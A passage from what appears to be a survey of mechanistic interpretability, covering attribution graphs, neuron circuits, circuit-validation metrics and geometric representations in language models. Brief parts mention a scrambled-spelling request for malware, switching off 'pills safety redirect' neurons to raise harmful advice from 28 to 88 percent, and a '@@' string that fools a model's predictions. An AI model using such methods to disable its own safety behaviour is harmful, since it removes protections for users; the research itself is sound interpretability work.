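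Size can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1-70B is larger than Gemma-3-27B. Ma and Rui's patching test also counted rhyming sounds, so it doesn't show that Gemma chooses a particular word at the newline or writes towards it. The evidence of backward planning across a whole line of verse still comes mainly from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### What attribution graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and they say that even in these cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

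One reason is that the graphs hold attention patterns fixed. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph links the earlier "Sally" to the output but doesn't explain why the model attended to it, which is the main thing to explain about an induction circuit. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases of this kind.

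Error nodes can be just as much of a problem. When someone used scrambled spelling to ask Haiku for malware, it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what triggered the refusal. The graphs also show only active features, although inactive ones can matter. Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress, so explaining why it makes up an answer requires showing what kept those features inactive.

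Learned features can be too narrow as well. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. Larger transcoders tended to have even narrower features.

The local replacement model can also react differently from the original model to the same disturbance. One layer after a disturbance, the changes in the two models pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4, and the gap grew over later layers. Influence scores between pairs of features did better, with a rank correlation of 0.72 against the effects of real ablations. A graph is therefore a reasonable source of hypotheses about what affects what, but it doesn't reliably show the exact size of effects many layers away.

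### Single neurons as nodes

Neurons are part of the model, so circuits made of them need no auxiliary network and contain no reconstruction errors. The usual objection is that such circuits would be far too large. Arora and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B on the subject-verb agreement benchmark from *Sparse Feature Circuits*. The benchmark has four sentence templates, some of which place another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each template, they ranked nodes on 300 pairs of prompts and tested the resulting circuits on 40 more, using the logit difference between the two verb forms.

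They judged each circuit by two numbers. The first is

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

where m_full is the metric for the whole model, m_none is its value with all candidate nodes at their average activations, and m_circuit is its value with only the circuit's nodes left alone. The second number, completeness, uses the same formula but ablates the circuit and leaves the other nodes alone. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness.

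Earlier comparisons used the coordinates of an MLP block's output, which are in theory as arbitrary as those of the residual stream. Using the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller. When Arora and colleagues scored nodes with integrated gradients, the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features. Scoring with RelP instead closed the gap, and about 200 neurons then gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. Attention heads were not candidate nodes in these circuits, so the heads kept working normally.

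This seems to conflict with Ameisen and colleagues, who found that transcoder features clearly beat neurons on their measures. But their baseline set all weakly active neurons to zero, and Arora and colleagues object that nobody had run the same tracing method on unaltered neurons. The agreement experiments also compared neurons with autoencoders, not cross-layer transcoders.

Even a small circuit can be hard to read. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, tracing kept 257 neurons, from which the researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. They say a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. RelP also treats attention weights as constants, so neuron graphs don't explain why a head attends where it does either.

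### Automated labels

Annotating one attribution graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours, so several teams have automated the work. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) describes each neuron with two lists, one of how much each prompt token contributed to the neuron's activation and one of how much the neuron contributed to each likely output token. Software then groups neurons that are similar on both lists. One language model writes candidate labels for each group, and another tries to predict the lists from each label alone. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and true values.

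Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, use a simpler method. They have a language model describe each feature and then sort the descriptions into groups, at a cost of 3 to 6 cents for a graph of about 80 nodes. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, group features by how they respond to a few specially written prompts. They test the groups by swapping one state's features for another's and checking whether the model outputs the other state's capital.

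| Test | Human | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues: predicting which tokens activate a group (correlation) | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Arora and colleagues: predicting a group's effect on the output (correlation) | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Patel and colleagues: finding the group's one feature among ten | 66.6% | 80.8% |
| Patel and colleagues: finding the five texts, out of ten, that activate the group | 81.8% | 81.7% |
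| Birardi and Paulo: successful swaps of a state capital | 38 of 49 | 40 of 49 |

Some of these comparisons give the automated methods an advantage. ADAG's scores use the best of 20 machine-written labels for each of eight groups, compared with one human expert's labels. Language models did the grading in the first four rows. For the Dallas prompt, the human annotator chose 21 features, while Birardi and Paulo's automatic groups contained 458, though random sets of the same size as the automatic groups produced no successful swaps.

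Grouping neurons automatically can also help explain a model's behaviour. ADAG studied a prompt that got Llama 3.1 8B to give harmful advice about taking pills in 28 percent of its answers. Switching off 13 neurons that the software had labelled "pills safety redirect" raised the share to 88 percent, though 21 percent of the answers became incoherent.

Patel and colleagues' method found the intermediate step, such as "Texas", in 97 of 100 two-step questions about capitals. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to capture the structure that researchers already knew about. People have trouble with arithmetic features too. Ameisen and colleagues made many mistakes when they labelled addition features from example texts alone. For example, they thought a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was for sums that end in 5. They caught the errors because they could plot each feature's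 response to all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, which can't be done for a feature about, say, refusing a request.

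## How do researchers test whether an explanation of a circuit is right?

A circuit proposed by a person or a search algorithm is a hypothesis about which parts of a model perform a task, and sometimes also about how they perform it. Researchers test these two claims in different ways, but a wrong or incomplete explanation can pass both kinds of test.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

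Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the usual criteria in *Interpretability in the Wild* and applied them to a circuit of 26 attention heads for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit and F the average logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. To run C alone, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over similar sentences with three unrelated names.

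Faithfulness requires a small gap between the model and the circuit:

|F(M) − F(C)|

The model scored 3.56 and the gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87 percent of the model's performance.

A faithful circuit can still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a model has two parts, A and B, either of which can supply the answer. The circuit {A} is perfectly faithful but omits B. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to stay similar after the same damage. For every subset K of the circuit, this gap should be small:

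|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

Suppose a model can answer using either component A or component B, and a proposed circuit contains only A. If researchers remove A from both the circuit and the model, the circuit has nothing left while the model still answers through B, so the proposed circuit fails the test. GPT-2 small has backup components like this. When Wang and colleagues disabled the heads that normally copy the name to the output, other heads took over and the logit difference fell by only 5 percent.

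Minimality requires every component v to matter in at least one setting. For each v there should be some subset K of the other components for which this difference is large:

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

The subset K is there because a spare part such as A matters only once B is gone.

The IOI circuit did well on minimality, since each head accounted for at least 1 percent of the model's logit difference in some setting. Its results on completeness were mixed. The gap was small for random subsets and for whole classes of heads, but a greedy search for the worst subsets found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the model's logit difference. Checking every subset is impractical, since even 26 heads have 67 million subsets.

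Faithfulness is a test of sufficiency, because it asks whether the circuit can do the task alone. A test of necessity removes the circuit and asks whether the task fails, but removing any large part of a model does some harm. Li and Subramani allow for this with a random control:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the full model

To measure whether a circuit is necessary, researchers compare the effect of removing it with the effect of removing a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. If accuracy starts at 90 percent and falls to 80 when the random set is removed and to 35 when the circuit is removed, necessity is 0.5, because the 45-point difference is half the original accuracy. For circuits of heads and MLP blocks, necessity was clearly positive on five of six tasks and low on Boolean logic. A circuit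 that is necessary for one task may matter just as much to other tasks.

### Testing the algorithm

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests the labels in a circuit, whereas the scores above would stay the same even if every label were wrong. If a label correctly describes what a component computes, certain changes to the component's input should make no difference. The researcher makes those changes by swapping in activations from other inputs, then checks whether the model performs as well as before.

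In the Dursley example, the early head supposedly passes the later one only the information that "D" came before "urs". If so, its output at "urs" could be swapped for its output at "ob" in a text about a Mr Dobson, because "ob" also follows "D". If the swap makes "urs" less likely, the head was passing on something else that matters. The full method treats every path from input to output separately. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the method impractical.

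Causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues brought to neural networks, compares the model with an explicit algorithm. The algorithm is a graph of variables, such as the carry in written addition. If the model implements the algorithm, then changing a variable in the algorithm should have the same effect as changing the matching activations in the model. In an interchange intervention, the new value comes from another input. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, illustrate this with two sums:

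1. The base prompt is "17+25=". The algorithm adds 7 and 5, writes 2 and carries 1. The tens digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 42.
2. The source prompt is "30+47=". Here 0 + 7 = 7, so the carry is 0.
3. The researcher reruns the algorithm on the base prompt but sets the carry to 0. The tens digit becomes 3 and the answer becomes 32.
4. The researcher runs the model on the source prompt and records the activations that are supposed to hold the carry.
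5. The researcher inserts these activations into the model's run on the base prompt. If the model now answers "32", it agrees with the algorithm.

Agreement is informative because random damage would probably not produce exactly 32. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of prompt pairs on which the model and the algorithm agree after the swap.

The carry might be spread over many neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS), also from Geiger and colleagues, therefore looks for a subspace, a small set of directions in the vector. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, write the swap as

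h = h_b + R(Rᵀh_s − Rᵀh_b)

where h_b and h_s are the residual vectors on the base and source prompts, and the columns of R are perpendicular directions of length 1. Take a single direction, (0.6, 0.8), with h_b = (5, 0) and h_s = (0, 10). The readings along this direction are 3 and 8, so the new vector is (5, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (8, 4). Its reading is 8, as in the source, and nothing has changed in the perpendicular direction. Training freezes the model and adjusts R until the patched model gives the algorithm's answers as often as possible.

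Feucht and colleagues used DAS on questions such as "what month is six months after August?" in Llama-3.1-8B. Just before one middle MLP block, they could swap the starting month, or the number of months to add, with over 95 percent accuracy. DAS did much worse when Mueller and colleagues tested it on the carry in addition, reaching only 65 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and 35 percent in Gemma-2 2B even at the best layer. These low scores could mean that the models don't carry the one as people do, or that they store the carry in a form DAS can't isolate.

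### Scores that depend on the ablation

Miller and colleagues retested the IOI circuit with small changes to the procedure. The original score of 87 percent came from replacing the outputs of whole heads with averages, separately at each token position. When they cut individual connections instead of whole heads, the median score rose well above 100 percent, meaning the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did. Some other combinations of choices gave scores below zero.

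The score even depended on whether researchers averaged across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 2 and 4. Both average 3, so averaging first gives a score of 100 percent. Dividing first gives 200 and 80 percent, which average 140 percent. Wang and colleagues had averaged first. Scores on single prompts also varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

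Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly defines the task, and they don't conclude that one procedure is correct. Setting activations to zero destroys the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include the components that compute it. Replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences preserves this information, so the circuit only has to choose between the names.

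The same argument explains why ACDC recovered the circuits of some compiled transformers only when it patched with zeros. In one of these models, a connection carried only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Patching it with zeros removes the positions, but patching it with another input's activations changes nothing. The reference circuits included this connection because they were based on patching with zeros. When Miller and colleagues used reference circuits that matched the type of patching, ACDC and two other methods recovered them perfectly.

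More recently, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) measured how much the circuits themselves change when researchers vary the ablation, the metric, the prompts and other choices within the range used in published implementations. On its instability measure, circuits of a fixed size scored 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size. For the one model and one task tested, the circuits therefore varied less than random ones, but they still depended heavily on choices that researchers could reasonably make either way. Similarly, paraphrasing the prompts can markedly change the circuits that EAP-IG finds. *Certified Circuits* (2026) responds to this problem with a method that guarantees a circuit will stay the same under limited changes to the set of examples.

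### Subspaces that the model doesn't use

DAS can succeed by activating a pathway that the model never uses on real inputs. Suppose a vector has two coordinates. The first is −1 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones, but no later layer reads it. The second is 0 on every real input, although later layers would change the verb if it were 1. DAS may choose the diagonal direction, (0.71, 0.71). Replacing a singular prompt's component along this direction with a plural prompt's changes the singular vector from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The second coordinate is now 1, so the verb changes and the test counts this as a success.

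Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described this illusion in 2023 and called such routes dormant pathways. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, including Geiger, replied in 2024. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), Wu's group argued, among other things, that DAS explanations still let people predict and manipulate the model. They also argued that there is nothing inherently wrong with an intervention that uses directions later layers ignore. This is a good defence if the aim is to control the model, but a weaker one if the aim is to describe what the model does when nobody intervenes.

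The problem can also arise with directions that are both active in normal use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) considers a model in which one direction separates "man" from "woman" and an unrelated one controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. By linking the two, DAS can make it look as if the model follows a rule that "The man next to the counter" takes "is" and "The woman next to the counter" takes "are". English has no such rule, and there is no reason to expect a competent model to learn it. The team found spurious features of this kind in real models, in grammatical agreement and in two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. If an absurd rule can score as well as a sensible one, high interchange accuracy is weak evidence for the sensible rule.

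### Many explanations for one network

Even without illusions of this sort, several incompatible explanations may pass the same test. Méloux and colleagues asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable, a statistical term for quantities whose values can be determined from data. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

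Researchers found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, each circuit's neurons could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways, for a total of over 45,000 interpretations. The researchers then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched the algorithms' variables. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

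The search did not require circuits to be minimal, so a circuit with a redundant connection counts separately from the same circuit without it. But Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the simplest or sparsest explanation still left more than one. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity.

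Richer tests can remove some of the ambiguity about which circuit is right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a model with two parts, A and B, that each copy the input, and the model outputs 1 if either part is 1. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} are all perfectly faithful, and choosing the smallest leaves {A} and {B} tied. But if A is set to 0 when the input is 1, the model still outputs 1, while the circuit {A} outputs 0. Only {A, B} matches the model under every such intervention on a single part.

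Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can look for alternatives to one they have found. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls a model's circuits non-unique if two different ones both preserve its performance on a task within a set tolerance, and measures their similarity by the share of connections they have in common. Bayat Makou and colleagues warn that researchers who treat one circuit as the only one for a task can overlook others that are equally valid. In Li and Subramani's experiments, the circuits that two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, found for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

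*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took groups of neurons that an analysis of a pre-trained model might report and tested every subset of each group. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. The XOR result therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much ambiguity to expect in a given case, but ambiguity clearly isn't confined to toy networks.

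How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, where two formulations assume different basic entities but make the same predictions. A researcher who only wants predictions may accept any explanation that predicts correctly, but one who claims to have found the model's algorithm has to rule out the alternatives.

### Alignment maps that do the work

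Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses a linear map to align a model's activations with an algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task can be aligned with any network that solves it. The proof relies on fairly weak assumptions, mainly that hidden states keep all the information about the input and that each output can be produced by some hidden state. In effect, the map can recover the input from the hidden state, compute the answer itself and write back a state that produces that answer.

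The proof shows only that such a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data. But the team also trained flexible non-linear maps on language models with random weights, which can't do IOI, and interchange accuracy on held-out prompts reached 100 percent. Linear maps came close to that only in a fully trained model that could do the task, so restricting the maps to linear ones does make the test informative.

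Using only linear maps risks missing information that a model stores non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pre-trained large language model storing a causal variable that way. This makes linear maps a reasonable default, though *Parasite Features* found that they still allow some false matches.

### Known circuits and the MIB benchmark

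Researchers can test circuit-finding methods on models whose circuits are already known. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to implement a known IOI circuit and measured how often each method ranked a real connection above one outside the circuit. The best version of EAP-IG scored 0.81, where chance is 0.5, while exact patching of one connection at a time scored 0.28. They ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, but they also note that the effect of changing one connection may not predict what happens when many change together. A circuit deliberately trained into a model may also differ from those that arise in ordinary training.

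For ordinary models there is no answer key, so MIB (the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark) compares faithfulness across circuit sizes. Let f(k) be the normalised faithfulness of the circuit that a method picks when it may keep a share k of the connections. The two scores are

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, for k from 0 to 1

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far a circuit's performance departs from the full model's in either direction, so 0 is best. If f, the circuit's performance relative to the full model's, is 1.5 for half of the circuit sizes and 0.5 for the rest, CPR is 1 but CMD is 0.5. A circuit that matched the full model at every size would also have a CPR of 1, but its CMD would be 0.

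EAP-IG was the best method on average in the original comparison. In Llama-3.1 8B, its CMD ranged from 0.00 on arithmetic to 0.22 on hard science questions, while random circuits scored about 0.75. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition on the benchmark. Combining several methods' scores gave the best CPR, and discarding connections whose effect changed sign between samples gave especially good CMD, but no method was best on both measures.

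The best CPR for IOI in GPT-2 small was 2.43, meaning that, averaged over circuit sizes, those circuits preferred the right name more than twice as strongly as the full model did. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) finds that a newer method, Matryoshka Attribution, also leads on CPR mostly because its circuits overshoot the full model. An explanation should match the model's behavior, so CMD is the better score for judging explanations.

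MIB also tests how well methods locate an algorithm's variables. The table gives results from Mueller and colleagues and from the later competition, measured as interchange accuracy at the best layer of Llama-3.1 8B.

| Method | Country of a city | Position of the right answer | Carry in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole vector | 53% | 68% | 45% |
| Swap selected coordinates | 59% | 73% | 58% |
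| Swap selected autoencoder features | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| DAS | 64% | 91% | 65% |
| DAS with a non-linear step (better of two versions) | 79% | 94% | 65% |

Autoencoder features did no better than the vector's own coordinates, a disappointing result for a tool meant to reveal a model's real variables. DAS has an advantage because it is trained on the algorithm's answers. The non-linear versions scored highest, but Arad and colleagues warn that these versions may be learning the variable themselves, as happened with the random networks.

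### Statistical tests and proofs

Claudia Shi and colleagues (2024) turned criteria like Wang and colleagues' into statistical hypothesis tests. They tested whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit and whether the circuit has unnecessary parts. Of six published circuits, those hard-coded into models met the criteria, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

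Jason Gross and colleagues (2024) set a higher standard by requiring a mathematical proof that a model reaches at least a certain accuracy. Running the model on every possible input proves this without any understanding of the mechanism, but it is feasible only for tiny models. A correct explanation of the mechanism should make a much shorter proof possible, and a short proof based on a poor explanation can guarantee only low accuracy. Gross and colleagues tried this on small transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers, and more faithful explanations gave guarantees closer to the model's true accuracy. The main obstacle was the many small, patternless errors that the explanations left out. In practice these errors may largely cancel, but a short proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all add up.

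## What shapes do representations take inside a model?

The parts of a circuit pass information to one another as vectors, so understanding a circuit requires knowing how those vectors encode properties such as the day of the week or the position of a disc on a board. The simplest scheme would give each property its own direction, and many of the field's tools assume this. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) split this assumption, known as the linear representation hypothesis, into two claims: that every representation lies along a one-dimensional line, and that a model's state is a sum of a few such representations at a time. They dispute only the first claim.

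### Decoding a representation and showing its use

A linear probe, the kind of classifier Ma and Rui used to predict rhymes, computes softmax(Wx), where x is the activation vector and W contains one direction for each possible label. If the probe is accurate on new inputs, x contains information about the label that a linear classifier can extract.

Later layers may not use the information a probe reads. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, they made little use of the rhyme information at the newline. Engels and colleagues cite a similar case, in which numbers between 0 and 100 formed a U shape in a model's activations but the shape played no causal role. A probe's accuracy can also mislead because the probe may be computing part of the answer itself, or detecting something trivial such as which tokens appeared. Researchers therefore compare its accuracy with a baseline, such as that of a probe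 on a network with random weights.

To show that a model uses a representation, they change it and check whether the output changes in the way the new value implies.

### Straight directions in Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a row of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token stood for the square where a player had moved, and nothing in the data described the board or the rules. The model's top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time. When the training data excluded all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, the error rate was still 0.02 percent,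 so memorised games can't explain the result.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 percent of the time at every layer, not much better than the error rate of about 27 percent for linear probes trained on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer got the error down to 1.7 percent, compared with about 26 percent on the random network. The model seemed to represent the board, but not as directions in its activations.

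Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used linear probes to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. The probes reached 99.6 percent accuracy with these labels, compared with about 75 percent for black and white.

Arithmetic explains the difference. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. A disc is black when m × t = 1, which happens when (m, t) is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and white when it is (1, −1) or (−1, 1). No straight line separates the black points from the white ones, so a linear probe for colour fails even if the model stores both m and t perfectly. A non-linear probe can compute m × t, which makes the model's representation look more complicated than it is.

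The 75 percent is even weaker evidence than it seems, because a probe can match it without access to the model. In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a linear probe on the model scored 74.5 percent with labels for black and white, while a baseline probe that saw only where players had placed discs, and not which discs were later flipped, scored 76.8 percent. With labels for "mine" and "theirs", the probe on the model scored 98.6 percent and the baseline 80.8 percent.

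Both teams also tested whether the model used its board representation to predict moves. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations by gradient descent until their probe reported a different state for one square. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each missing or illegal move as an error. The model averaged 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. On boards that no legal game could produce, it averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the intervention. Nanda and colleagues used a simpler intervention, adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream at several layers. Their average was 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the intervention.

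The model seems to hold only one such copy of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that after researchers deleted the probe's directions and trained a new linear probe, accuracy fell from 99.4 percent to 33 percent, no better than guessing among three labels. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the directions, when projected onto a plane, form the board's grid, with neighbouring squares next to each other. Some of that pattern may come from the move data, since Li and colleagues saw a jumbled grid even in probes of a random network.

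Even here, the board representation doesn't fully explain the model's predictions. From about move 30, the right moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board does. Editing the board still changes the predictions at that stage (0.112 errors against 1.988), so Nanda and colleagues suspect that the model uses simpler circuits alongside the board representation when most empty squares are legal moves.

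Othello-GPT is a small model trained only on Othello, but *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found similar board features in seven language models trained on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5.

### Circles for days and months

The days of the week fit a circle better than a line, because Sunday is as close to Monday as Tuesday is. A circle needs two dimensions, but two dimensions could also be two separate features. Engels and colleagues call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts, and dog breeds might be parts that never occur together. The two coordinates of a point on a circle are not independent, because knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other,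 and they are usually active together, because neither is usually zero. Real data rarely meet these conditions exactly, so the team measured how close each cluster of features came to meeting them.

Engels and colleagues found the circles with sparse autoencoders. Two directions are enough to describe the plane containing a circle of days of the week, but both would be active for most days, which the sparsity penalty discourages. The autoencoder instead tends to learn many directions around the circle, each similar to its neighbours. Engels and colleagues grouped features with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and looked at the shape these activations formed. In GPT-2 small, days, months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in calendar order, as did days and months in Mistral 7B.

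Interventions in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B supported the idea that the models use these circles to answer questions about adding days or months. But Feucht and colleagues have since found that a model can represent a cyclic concept on a circle without using that circle to calculate.

The evidence is mixed on whether points between two days on the weekday circle represent times in between, such as Monday night for a point between Monday and Tuesday. Engels and colleagues found some support for this, as adding an early or late time of day moved the activation towards the previous or next day. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested the idea in Llama-3.1-8B with prompts of the form "It was {time} on {day}." Clock times turned the activation in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated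 to time, such as "very rainy", turned it by similar amounts. Almost all the variation between hours (99.8 percent) lay outside the plane of the circle.

They also used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation along the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted, while moving it the same distance along a direction outside the circle shifted the hour by one or two. They also found no natural text that filled the gaps. In nearly 50,000 excerpts from web pages, each ending in the name of a day, the activations formed seven clusters.

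Small disturbances affected later layers less when they were made near one of the seven days than when they were made between two of them. This pattern weakened but did not disappear when Gupta and colleagues excluded the weekday names from the output, so it is not fully explained by the vocabulary having only seven such names. The evidence therefore favours seven separate states in calendar order over a continuous dial, at least for this concept.

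### A curve for counting characters

Some quantities take many more than seven values. In text with a fixed line width, such as old emails, a line breaks before the first word that wouldn't fit. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these breaks. In the paper's main example, lines hold at most 50 characters and the current one has 42. The natural continuation, " aluminum.", would add ten more, so the right prediction is a newline. Tokens don't come with character counts, so the model has to add up the length of the current line, compare it with the width of earlier lines and then account for the length of the next word.

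A linear probe can predict the current character count after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect). But when Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150, the averages traced a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and six dimensions captured 95 percent of their variance. Ten learned features cover the curve in overlapping stretches. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The stretches get wider as the count grows.

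The model represents the counts along a curve partly because a curve can separate them while keeping the vectors similar in length. To represent 150 counts along a line, the model would need some very long vectors or would have to put neighbouring counts very close together.

A curve also lets an attention head compare two numbers. Attention scores are dot products, so with one dimension a head could only multiply the count i by the width k. That gives 38 × 40 = 1,520 for a line that is nearly full, and 50 × 150 = 7,500 for one with 100 characters to spare. But suppose the model places each number n on a circle at (cos θn, sin θn), and a head rotates the count forward by ε characters. The score becomes

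cos(θ(k − i − ε))

which is highest when exactly ε characters remain, whatever the line width. Haiku's curve is more complicated than a circle, but some of its heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, work in much this way. Their query and key matrices align each count with a slightly larger width, so they attend to the previous newline when the current line is almost full.

A single boundary head can't distinguish all the values in the relevant range. The first one the team describes gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left. Other heads in the same layer use different offsets, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes all the values.

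When the model makes its final decision about whether to break the line, it represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Once the two vectors are added, a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. The researchers placed such a boundary using average activations, and on real data it distinguished newlines from other tokens with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

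Many heads in the first two layers together produce the character count. A first-layer head roughly multiplies the number of tokens since the newline by four, the average token length, and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. The output of each of these heads lies almost along a straight line, and the curve appears only when the outputs are added together. Five first-layer heads together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across both layers reach 0.97.

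To test the account, the team first deleted the six dimensions that hold the count. This had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a newline. They then replaced the count in the "aluminum" example:

a_new = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

Here a is the original activation, and μ₄₂ and μ_c are the average activations at 42 characters and at some other count c. Making this change within the six dimensions, at the last two tokens and in three early layers, was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line.

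Gurnee and colleagues also devised a kind of optical illusion for the model. Some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@", a delimiter in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" example, without lengthening the line, drew attention away from the previous newline and disrupted the prediction of a line break. Most of 180 other two-character strings had only a moderate effect, and the few that seriously disrupted the prediction mostly looked like code. The explanation led to a new way of fooling the model, which is a harder test than fitting the examples it came from.

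The account doesn't explain how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines, or how it handles words that take more than one token. It's also unclear how far the account applies to other models. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* tested open models on the same task and found that size alone doesn't determine how well a model predicts newlines.

### What happens to tools built on directions

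Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes and patching but made little progress, partly because they probed for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They worked out what to look for from the features a sparse autoencoder had learned, although those features are straight directions and the model represents the count as a curve.

Researchers call such curves and surfaces manifolds. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) describe the word as partly convention and "partly hope". They distinguish three ways an autoencoder can represent a manifold. In compact capture, a few features are active everywhere on the manifold and act as its coordinates. In shattering, each feature covers its own small stretch. In dilution, which lies between the two, many partly redundant features overlap.

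The team trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and kept those that explained over 85 percent of the variance. For each manifold, they added features one at a time, starting with the most useful. The results showed dilution, because reconstruction quality levelled off only after they had added many more features than the number of dimensions the manifold occupies.

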